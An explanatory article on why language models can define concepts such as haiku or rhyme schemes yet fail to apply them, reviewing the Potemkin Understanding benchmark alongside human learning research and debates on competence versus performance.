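# Gaps between explaining a concept and applying it in language models

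## What it means to explain a concept and to apply it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often define a concept correctly but then fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, what an ABAB rhyming scheme is. It correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing and asked for a word that would make the poem ABAB. The word had to rhyme with "out", which ended the first line, but GPT-4o supplied "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

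GPT-4o had the rule right and could tell that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme, which is all a person needs to know to reject "soft". The model may have matched the wrong pair of lines, since "soft" sounds close to "frost" and "lost", which end the second and fourth lines, but this is a guess. The researchers chose this single exchange to introduce a benchmark of 32 concepts, so it does not show how common such failures are.

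### Concepts and facts

A concept is a rule that sorts things into instances and non-instances. Haiku is a concept: a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables is an instance, and a limerick is not. Mancoridis and colleagues use haiku as an example of a concept, and they exclude the fact that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 because no general rule lies behind it. Knowing that fact therefore gives someone no rule to apply to other cases. Someone who can state the rule for haikus ought to be able to apply it to any poem, including one nobody has written yet, which is why a gap between explanation and application is possible.

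They also define the idea formally. Let *X* be the set of all strings of text that bear on a concept. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f*: *X* → {0, 1} that gives a string 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it does not. One interpretation, *f\**, is correct. A person who believes that any three-line poem is a haiku has an *f* that agrees with *f\** on every true haiku and every sonnet but disagrees on three-line poems with the wrong syllable counts. Since *X* contains candidate definitions as well as candidate examples, a correct explanation is just one more string on which *f* and *f\** agree. Whether it is good evidence about the rest of *f* depends on who is answering, and the argument about exams relies on this point.

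Many concepts don't sort every case clearly into examples and non-examples. Almost anyone can count syllables, but it takes judgement to decide whether a writer is committing the sunk cost fallacy, which means carrying on with something only because of what they have already put into it. Mancoridis and colleagues had to settle such labels by a majority vote of psychologists. Some of a model's apparent errors on these concepts may be disagreements about the label.

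### Six kinds of test

Defining a concept is the usual test of explanation. The other tests in the table all test application. Mancoridis and colleagues use the first four tests in the table. Executing and acting matter more for procedures.

| Test | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Define | State the rule | What is a haiku? |
| Classify | Decide whether a text is an instance | Is this poem a haiku? |
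| Generate | Produce a new instance, usually under constraints | Write a haiku about friendship with the word "shield" in it |
| Edit | Change or complete a text so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one | Fill the blank so that this poem is a haiku |
| Execute | Carry out a procedure on particular inputs | List the guesses that a search procedure makes when the secret number is 37 |
| Act | Choose moves in a situation where they take effect | Play the guessing game against someone |

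GPT-4o failed an editing test of this kind. It correctly described a haiku as three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. The researchers then showed it a poem whose first line was a blank followed by "man", and asked what could fill the blank to make the poem a haiku. The line needed four more syllables, such as "melancholy", but GPT-4o answered "Old", which has only one.

The application tests differ in how often a guess succeeds and how much freedom the model has. Random guessing gets about half of all yes/no classifications right but almost never produces a haiku. In generation, a model can choose an easy instance or repeat a famous one from its training text, though constraints such as a theme and a required word make this harder. Editing leaves even less freedom because most of the text is already fixed.

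A standard way of finding a secret whole number between 1 and 100 illustrates the last two tests. The guesser names the middle of the remaining range, rounding down, and discards whatever the reply rules out. A model explains the procedure by stating that rule. To execute it, the model receives the secret number, say 37, and lists the guesses: 50, then 25 (the middle of 1 to 49), then 37 (the middle of 26 to 49). To act on it, the model plays against a person who replies only "higher" or "lower", and every guess is final. A model that correctly works out that its next guess should be 25 but then submits 30 shows a knowing–doing gap, because it has stated the procedure and executed the step but still played the wrong move.

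### How a language model produces text

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of the name DeepSeek, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as eight letters. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, the program picks one and adds it, and the cycle repeats. The probabilities come from training, which adjusts the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text.

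Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it and regularly produced ungrammatical sentences. A trigram model filling in the blank in the winter poem would use only "cat, sitting", but the blank has to rhyme with a word ten words back. GPT-4o had the entire poem in its input, including the word "out", so missing context doesn't explain its error.

Tokens matter particularly for poetry because they do not show their letters, syllables or sound, which a model has to learn in training. Some failures on rhymes and haikus may therefore come from how the model receives text and have little to do with its grasp of the concept. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists the use of tokens instead of characters as one of the difficulties that reasoning overcomes.

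Reasoning here means chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. It can help because this text becomes part of the model's input. For example, a model that first writes out the syllables of "Old man" one by one has the count in its input when it answers. Users can ask for a chain of thought in the prompt. Reasoning-trained models write long ones without being asked, usually because of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning-trained model. GPT-4o is not, so its trouble with the cat poem may not carry over to models that are. Chain of thought also makes explanation and application slightly harder to compare, since a model may write down the definition of a haiku while judging one.

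Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with fixed rules for grading the answers. Many of the questions come from exams written for people.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers draw a related distinction between knowing that and knowing how. Knowing that Turin is in Italy is knowledge of a fact, while knowing how to play the piano seems to be something else. In a chapter of *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued against the view, now called intellectualism, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Knowledge How*, most philosophers sided with Ryle for a long time, but the debate has reopened in the last twenty years.

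One of Ryle's arguments, from 1946, adapts a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion, but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the step that seems to be missing, that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher can go on forever adding statements to link the previous ones to the conclusion. Ryle concluded that people show they know a rule by acting in accordance with it, and that citing the rule is no substitute.

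The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same difficulty with swimming. An instructor points to a swimmer and says, truly, that this is a way in which the learner could swim too. The learner believes this but might still drown in the pool. Intellectualists usually reply that the learner has the right proposition, but that knowing how requires grasping it in a practical form. Critics find this notion obscure, or suspect that it assumes the knowing how it is meant to explain. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it precise by analogy with a computer program, which breaks a task into parts that the system can already perform. On that account, a model that recites the halving procedure but cannot find the middle of 26 and 49 does not have the procedure in practical form.

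Researchers can run experiments on language models without settling this, because the experiments compare one kind of answer with another and don't require that a model know anything in Ryle's sense. The analogy with people is also imperfect, because reciting a definition is itself a performance, and one that language models are especially well practised in. Definitions of the haiku appear in many similar wordings in reference works and textbooks, while haikus about friendship that contain the word "shield" are presumably rare. That difference alone is reason to expect models to produce better definitions than haikus.

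### Directions of the gap

In the cat poem, the model explained the rule correctly but chose the wrong word. People can often apply a concept that they can't explain. Ryle observed that teachers, magistrates and novelists apply words such as "careful", "logical" and "witty" well enough every day, yet many people "can talk sense with concepts but cannot talk sense about them". He compared them to people who know their way around their own parish but cannot draw or read a map of it. Native speakers likewise use most of their language's grammar correctly without being able to explain it. The same may be true of a language model, so its fluent English is weak evidence that it can state the grammatical rules it follows.

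There can also be a gap within application, between generating an instance of a concept and recognising one. In the cat poem, GPT-4o failed to produce a rhyming pair but then correctly judged that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, so its generation was worse than both its recognition and its explanation. Generation would be better than recognition if a model offered "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme, a near rhyme whose sounds are similar but not identical, and then denied in a separate query that the pair was one. Mancoridis and colleagues use this pair to illustrate how they check models against their own examples. "Time" and "mine" do make a slant rhyme, so the model's generation would be right and its judgement wrong. Without an independent check of the pair, the contradiction would show only that the model had made a mistake somewhere.

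The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it recognises them. A model can be better at either task.

### The same concept at comparable difficulty

These comparisons are fair only if both questions concern the same concept and are about equally hard. Otherwise an ordinary difference in difficulty looks like a gap. This is hard to arrange because applying a concept nearly always requires some other skill. Filling the blank before "man" requires knowing the haiku rule and counting syllables, so a model that answers "Old" may simply have miscounted. Asking it how many syllables "Old man" has would help check this. The rhyme example includes a similar check. GPT-4o's last answer is evidence that it did not fail simply because it couldn't tell what rhymes with "out", though a single yes/no answer can be right by luck.

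Differences in length can also make the comparison unfair. Suppose a model carries out each step of a procedure correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It would fail nearly two runs in three despite applying the rule correctly at almost every step, while stating the rule might take only one sentence. The mismatch between tasks can also favor application, as when researchers compare a full definition of an obscure term with a yes/no question that random guessing would get right half the time.

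Failures on short tasks are the clearest evidence of a gap between explaining a concept and applying it. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together exceed the third. But when Mancoridis and colleagues gave it sides of 7 and 2 and asked for a length that would complete a triangle, it answered 4. A single addition shows that this is wrong, since 4 and 2 make only 6. Another of their tasks asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes in which no player can do better without another doing worse), sometimes with the added condition that no number may repeat. Plenty of people who can define Pareto optimality would need several attempts at this, so failing it is weaker evidence of a gap than the triangle error. The researchers considered whether their tasks might also be too hard for people. They responded with a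 handful of selected failures that a person who understood the concept would not make, but gave no figure for how people score on the same questions.

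## Why exams for people treat a good explanation as a sign of ability

An exam includes only a few of the many possible questions, and examiners treat the answers as evidence of how the person would answer the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works for people because they misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, each of which produces consistent errors. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a teacher can find it by reading one or two. If language models misunderstand concepts in other ways, the same exam may not reveal their mistakes.

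### Keystones

Formally, an interpretation marks each string as valid (1) or not (0). Let *F_h* be the set of interpretations that people hold, including the correct one, *f\**. A keystone is a minimal set *S* of questions such that the only *f* in *F_h* that agrees with *f\** on all of *S* is *f\** itself. A person who misunderstands the concept will therefore get at least one question in *S* wrong.

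Suppose that people hold only the first three interpretations in this table.

| Interpretation | The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A true haiku | A poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Haikus run 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any three-line poem is a haiku | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accepts the definition, misjudges the poems | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The definition is a keystone by itself because both of the mistaken people reject it, but the true haiku is not, because the person who accepts any three-line poem gets it right. If a model answers as in the bottom row, it gets the definition question right and misjudges both poems, so the definition no longer separates those who understand haikus from those who don't. Mancoridis and colleagues call it potemkin understanding when a model answers every question in a keystone correctly but its *f* is not *f\**.

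*F_l* is the set of interpretations that any language model could hold. The paper's formal result is that keystones are valid tests for models if *F_l* = *F_h*. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a keystone would also work if models had only some of the human misunderstandings, or if they had new ones that its questions happened to catch. The formal result does not establish the abstract's stronger claim that exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand as people do. A single potemkin is still enough to show that a particular keystone fails for a particular model.

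The larger *F_l* is, the more damage it does. In the worst case it contains every possible function. With 20 relevant strings there are then 2²⁰ interpretations, about a million, and each correct answer rules out half of those that remain. Five correct answers leave 32,768 candidates, only one of which is right, and the examiner has to ask all 20 questions to be sure. Real models surely don't reach this extreme, since training pushes them to treat similar strings alike, but only experiments can show how far their interpretations extend beyond *F_h*.

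Exam scores still help predict how a model will do on similar questions. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of questions from AP exams, the college-level tests that American high-school students take, should get about 95% on another random sample of them. It is doubtful whether the score also predicts how well the model will do the other things people would expect of a high scorer.

Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it claims to. For example, a vocabulary test in tiny print partly measures eyesight. Under the keystone argument, validity also depends on the population taking the test, so the same questions could measure understanding in students and something else in models.

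In their benchmark, Mancoridis and colleagues use a definition as the keystone for each concept, and models often failed to apply concepts they had defined correctly. They concede that a definition may be too little. Few teachers would believe that a student understood the quadratic formula until the student had used it a few times. So they simulated longer keystones, which required a correct definition plus several correct classifications, and checked whether models that passed could answer ten more classification questions. The longer keystones helped only modestly.

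### Students who can state Newton's laws

Physics teachers have good evidence on whether people who state a concept correctly understand it. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test that requires almost no calculation. Each question mixes the answer that follows from Newton's laws with wrong answers that common sense suggests. Most physics professors thought the questions too trivial to be informative until they saw how poorly their own students did.

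Newton's third law, for example, implies that when a truck hits a small car, each pushes on the other with equal force. Students tend to think that the heavier or more active vehicle pushes harder, and Hestenes and colleagues found this belief even in some physics graduate students. Hestenes reported in 1998 that nearly 80% of students could state the third law at the start of an introductory college course. Judging by their answers on the inventory, fewer than 15% fully understood it by the end.

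Scores on the whole test were also low. In regular physics classes at Arizona high schools, 612 students averaged 27% before the course and 48% after it. At Arizona State University, 139 students went from 52% to 63%. Even at Harvard, 186 students in a regular course averaged 77% at the end, just below the researchers' 80% threshold for thinking in Newton's terms.

These results support half of what Mancoridis and colleagues assume, that wrong answers follow patterns. Hestenes and colleagues sorted them into 28 misconceptions, such as the belief that motion requires a force to keep it going. The results count against the other half, that a definition can serve as a keystone. If people can state the third law and still misjudge the collision, then *F_h* contains interpretations like the one in the bottom row of the table, and stating the law is not a keystone. The formal argument still holds,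 but it is harder to say that a model which defines a concept and then misapplies it has failed in a way no human would.

Human errors are also less consistent than the 5-8-5 example suggests. An interpretation gives each string one fixed answer, but Hestenes and colleagues describe commonsense beliefs about force as vague and dependent on the situation, and they found that only people who really understood Newton's ideas answered consistently. According to *The role of competing knowledge structures in undermining learning*, students were more likely to add up forces where they shouldn't if a question's wording reminded them of Newton's second law. One inconsistent model of the third law persisted through a semester of teaching and may have grown stronger.

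Force may be an unusually hard case, though, because students arrive in class with years of experience that seems to contradict Newton. Hardly any arrive with a conflicting idea of what a haiku is, so correctly defining a haiku is probably better evidence that a student can apply the concept than correctly defining force is.

### Knowledge without use and use without knowledge

Educators use the term inert knowledge for things that people can recall when asked but don't use to solve problems. In classic experiments from the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumor with rays without burning the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. About 10% of students found it unaided, compared with about 30% of those who had first read a story about a general who splits up an army so that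 it converges on a fortress. When the experimenters told students that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%. The hint contained nothing about rays or tumors, so many of these students already knew what they needed but hadn't seen that it applied.

People can also have a skill that they can't describe. In 1984 Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent had people run a simulated sugar factory, setting the size of the workforce each turn to hit a production target. Practice made them better at running the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their performance, unless they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them.

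A third line of research compares how well people think they understand something with how well they can explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate on a 7-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in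 total.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding, and trying to explain exposed the gap, so the illusion doesn't count against explanation as a test. One likely cause of the illusion, which *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behavior. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it. Most people who can use a zipper would do badly on an exam that asked them to explain how it works. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that professional scientists may not be so different.

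In people, the link between explaining a rule and applying it is real but varies in strength. It is probably strong when using the rule takes only skills that people already have, such as counting syllables, and no older belief competes with it. It is weak for Newton's laws after an ordinary course. Practice in using the rule, with someone pointing out where it applies, seems to strengthen the link more than hearing the rule again. Malcolm Wells taught his classes by a method he had developed, and their scores on the force inventory rose from 28% to 64%, and from 42% to 78% in his honors classes. But those classes had only 18 and 30 students, and Wells helped write the test, although the paper reports that he was careful not to teach to it. When other Arizona teachers used his method after six weeks of training, their students' results barely changed.

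None of these studies asked how often people who can define a haiku fail to complete one.

### What people infer from a model's answer

People apply their habits of inference to machines too. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks that ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

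For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it could answer the other. People thought, for example, that a model's answer to a question about a sitcom had no bearing on whether it could do arithmetic. The changes they did make were predictable. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict from the text which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the model's first answer was right. Wrong answers changed people's estimates more often than right ones did. BERT's predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

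Some of these inferences failed badly. Participants who saw Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answer that Hume based morality on sympathy became more confident that it could tell which of two stories described a clear moral wrong. In one story the narrator stabs someone, and in the other a parent takes away a child's games as a punishment, but the model still answered incorrectly. We could safely expect a person who knows about Hume to judge the stories correctly, because almost everyone learns that stabbing people is wrong before they learn any moral philosophy.

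This way of generalizing can make a more capable model worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model do well may trust it with all three subjects. If the user asks it equally many questions in each, it gets a third of them wrong. The user trusts the first model only with arithmetic, so it gets none wrong.

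To see whether this happens with real models, they scored eight of them by how well people's estimated beliefs matched the models' successes and failures. For each question the score is *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, *b* is the person's belief that it will, and *α* sets how much mistakes matter. They averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. With *α* = 1, which suits a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569. With *α* = 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure, it scored lowest, at 0.379.

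That reversal is modest. At such a high *α*, almost the whole score comes from questions the model got wrong, and the best of the eight, a much weaker model called Alpaca, scored only 0.392. In both cases, people would have given the model a roughly 60% chance of being right on questions it missed. The results are stronger evidence that one answer told people very little about where any of these models would fail. The models are also old, and users with more experience of chatbots may have learned to generalize better.

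A fluent explanation could make such mistakes more likely. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when they trust its source, and that easy access to AI answers will make this more common.

### What a gap in a model implies

GPT-4o defined a haiku correctly but then wrongly completed one with "Old". Mancoridis and colleagues would conclude that its definition had never shown understanding. The blog post *Performance and Competence* reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks holds a similar view. He thinks a person who performs one sophisticated task can probably perform many others, but that the same performance by a machine is not a sign of general competence.

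The best argument against treating a model's good explanation as a sign of ability is that this inference rests on facts about people that nobody has established for models. One of these facts is that people find memorizing hard. A student who has to define 32 concepts will often find it easier to understand them than to memorize 32 paragraphs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out that models can store an immense number of memorized answers and shortcuts, so behavior that shows understanding in a person may not show it in a model.

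Critics can reply that this argument idealizes people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that "anthropofabulation", his term for scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence, threatens such comparisons. The physics students illustrate his concern well. The argument under criticism also doesn't show that models lack understanding, since a model might understand haikus even if its definition of one is poor evidence that it does.

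Others would ask what else the task demanded of the model. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows from linguistics Noam Chomsky's distinction between what a system knows (its competence) and what it does when tested (its performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. Psychologists concluded that babies know unsupported objects fall but have poor control of their hands. Firestone was writing about image classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to language models, whose trouble with syllables may be a similar limit on performance.

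Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, make the fullest case for this reading. They complain that researchers readily question a model's successes but take its failures at face value. In one of their examples, an early study found that people handled sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Another example is Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat an internal computation as many times as the user allows. It had to fill a blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the blank "were too big".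 After a few repetitions it favored "jars", and after more repetitions, with no further learning, it switched to the right answer, "glow sticks".

Hidden competence can be used to excuse any failure. Firestone suggests guarding against this by removing the obstacle and testing again. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that the ability was missing. A similar test for a model would supply the syllable counts and check whether it then chooses a word that fits. The result could still be disputed, because Millière and Rathkopf count an obstacle as external only if it is conceptually separate from the ability, and someone who can't count syllables arguably doesn't fully have the concept of a haiku.

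Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own mechanism inside the network: connecting different descriptions of the same thing, keeping track of facts about the world, and grasping a principle that unifies many facts. They therefore think it is a mistake to ask for a yes-or-no answer on whether a model understands. Their clearest example of grasping a principle is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, where totals wrap around as on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network soon got all its training sums right but most new ones wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers examined the network's internals and found that it turned each number into an angle, combined the angles using the trigonometric formulas for sums, and read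 off the result.

Millière and Rathkopf cite the same experiment because memorized answers kept the network's scores on new sums low for a while after the general method had formed. They see this as interference hiding a competence. Beckmann and Queloz see it as typical of language models, in which many mechanisms of very different quality run side by side and nothing reliably oversees them. They cite research that found a circuit in language models that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, though other mechanisms can override its output when the premises are implausible. For example, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if one premise is that all vegetations are institutions.

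The best evidence that recitation and reasoning are partly separate in language models is an experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few specific inputs. The model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. If recitation and reasoning do depend on partly different machinery, a model could easily recite a textbook definition of the haiku without being able to use it reliably. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues similarly that neural networks in general have real understanding, but that it is "fractured" into pieces that each work locally. He leaves language models for separate treatment.

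On this account, the correct definition and the wrong word can both be evidence, but about different parts of the model. A user who sees only the answers can't tell which mechanism produced them, and Beckmann and Queloz accept that this undermines trust even in a model that usually succeeds. Their best example of a model that has grasped a principle is a network that adds modulo 113. That network has no words, so it can apply its rule but can't state it. The example therefore doesn't show how a definition that a chatbot recites connects to whatever mechanism the chatbot uses on a poem.

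## Defining and using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology

Mancoridis and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how often models misapply concepts they can define, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. It covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. All seven came out in 2024 or early 2025 and are well behind current models.

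Seven models each defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves. They accepted a definition of a Shakespearean sonnet, for example, only if it included the rhyme scheme ABAB CDCD EFEF GG and iambic pentameter throughout. The models then had to classify, generate and edit instances of the concepts. The researchers calculated a potemkin rate, the share of application questions that a model got wrong, counting only the concepts it had defined correctly.

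The number of graded answers varied a lot between tasks:

| Domain | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques (12 concepts) | 840 | 84 | 84 |
| Game theory (9 concepts) | 630 | 63 | 630 |
| Psychological biases (11 concepts) | 560 | 77 | 77 |
| Total | 2,030 | 224 | 791 |

Mancoridis and colleagues say the dataset has 3,159 labelled data points, but the table adds up to 3,045, or 3,269 with the definitions. They don't explain the difference, which is too small to affect any result.

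The 32 concepts include haiku but not ABAB rhyme or the triangle inequality, so the data does not include the cat poem or the triangle with sides of 7 and 2.

### Poems, payoff tables and Reddit posts

The literary techniques range from familiar ones such as analogy to obscure ones such as accismus, which means pretending to refuse something one wants. For each technique, the researchers collected five true and five false examples for the models to classify. They wrote some themselves and took others from recent poetry competitions, choosing poems newer than each model's training data. With older poems, a model might recognise a famous sonnet only because it was labelled as one in the training data.

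For generation, they combined each technique with a theme, a rule of form and a required word, each picked at random from a list of 20 options that GPT-4o had written. For example, they could ask for a Shakespearean sonnet about a hobby that contains the word "nectar" and no pronouns. For editing, they removed key words from an example and asked the model to complete it as either a true or a false instance. They graded both tasks themselves.

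Mancoridis and colleagues give an example of failure from Mistral-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven. It correctly defined a slant rhyme, but when they asked for one, it offered "glow" and "leather", which don't sound alike at all.

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economics PhD students wrote five true and five false instances of each concept for classification, and computer programs checked the models' answers on the other two tasks. One of the concepts is the symmetric game, in which a player's payoff depends on the two moves and not on who makes them. Llama 3.3 defined this correctly. The researchers then asked it to change an example so that the game was no longer symmetric, and it produced this (the first number in each cell is the first player's payoff):

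| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses A | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| First player chooses B | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Whoever chooses A gets 2 and whoever chooses B gets 1, so the game is still symmetric. Changing any single number would have made it asymmetric.

For the psychological biases, the researchers took 40 posts from r/AmIOverreacting, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel or a worry and ask whether they are overreacting. They paired each post with two of the 11 biases, which made 80 yes/no questions. Three psychologists hired through the freelancing site Upwork voted on each one. In the generation task, a model had to write an example that showed two given biases but not a third. In the editing task, it had to supply one line of dialogue to introduce a bias into a post or remove it. Psychologists graded these answers too.

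Qwen2-VL, for example, correctly defined the sunk cost fallacy. When asked to suggest something the writer of a post could have included to show the fallacy, it proposed "I don't want to waste any more time arguing about this." This shows the opposite of the fallacy, since someone committing it would keep arguing because of the time already spent.

### What a rate of 0.55 means

The models defined the concepts correctly in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%), but did much worse at applying them. In this table, each value in the first column of figures is half the corresponding value in the second, and the last two columns give the rates for generation and editing.

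| Model | Classification errors | Potemkin rate, classify | Potemkin rate, generate | Potemkin rate, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 24.5% | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
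| Overall | 27.5% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A score of 0.55 means that the models got about 72.5% of the classification questions right. The score is twice the error rate because a model that tossed a coin for every yes/no question would get half of them wrong. On this scale, tossing a coin gives 1 and a perfect record gives 0.

Doubling the error rate makes the numbers look worse, but it corrects for lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to 45% of the questions and guesses the other 55%, half of its guesses will be right, so its error rate will be 27.5%. Doubling that gives 0.55, the share of questions it guessed. Real models don't divide questions so neatly into known and unknown, but the doubled figure is probably still fairer to compare with generation, where guesses are rarely right.

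The generation and editing rates are plain error rates, so models failed about 40% of those tasks. Some readers have mistakenly halved these rates too, arriving at 20%. The breakdown by domain confirms that the rates are not doubled. Gemini's rate for generating game-theory examples is 1.00 with a standard error of zero, which is possible only if it failed every prompt. If that rate were doubled, Gemini would have failed four and a half of nine prompts, which is impossible.

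The conference version of the table also has an error. Mancoridis and colleagues list the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the seven models' rates average 0.55, the figure they give in other versions of the paper.

### Differences between the domains

The overall rates conceal large differences between the three domains. These are simple averages of the seven models' rates:

| Domain | Classification errors | Potemkin rate, classify | Potemkin rate, generate | Potemkin rate, edit |
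|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 21% | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Models were best at classifying examples in game theory and worst in psychology, but the order was reversed when they generated examples. Claude passed every generation and editing task on psychological biases but disagreed with the psychologists' labels on 31% of the Reddit questions.

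The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 answers. Weighting the three domains equally would lower the rate from 0.40 to about 0.35.

Game theory also accounts for about half of the failures in generation, although it supplied little more than a quarter of the prompts. Gemini and Qwen2-VL each failed all nine game theory prompts, while Claude failed only two. The prompts were demanding; one kind asked for a game in which the first player picks among three actions with given probabilities and the second player's best reply is a particular action. Graders checked whether answers met the constraints, so a model could also fail by giving a valid example of the concept that broke one of them.

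Some of these prompts had no correct answer. When the researchers asked for a symmetric game, half the time they also required every number in the payoff table to be different. This is impossible because two players who make the same move in a symmetric game get the same payoff. The prompts for iterated dominance may have had a similar flaw. Players repeatedly rule out strategies that are always worse than another, which can only shrink the table. The prompts specified a starting size and a final size, using numbers from 1 to 9, but Mancoridis and colleagues do not mention a rule that the final table had to be smaller. They may have had such a rule and left it out.

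These flaws don't explain most of the failures. Even if every prompt for both concepts was impossible, the models still failed more than 60% of the other game-theory prompts. But the prompts were difficult construction puzzles, so the failures don't show that models misunderstand 71% of the game theory they can define.

### Longer keystones

A single correct definition is a low standard for a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues seem to set a higher one in the conference version, where they write that someone who can define a haiku and also give a few examples would earn their confidence.

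Their simulation of longer keystones, which require *k* correct classifications as well as the definition, suggests how much a stricter test would help. With the definition alone, models that passed got all ten further questions right at a rate of 0.19, averaged over concepts and excluding models that did no better than chance. Adding four classifications raised the rate to 0.40.

Requiring ten correct answers out of ten is a strict standard. A student who gets 95% of such questions right would meet it only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). So even with a result of 0.19, models could have answered many questions correctly on the other 81% of concepts.

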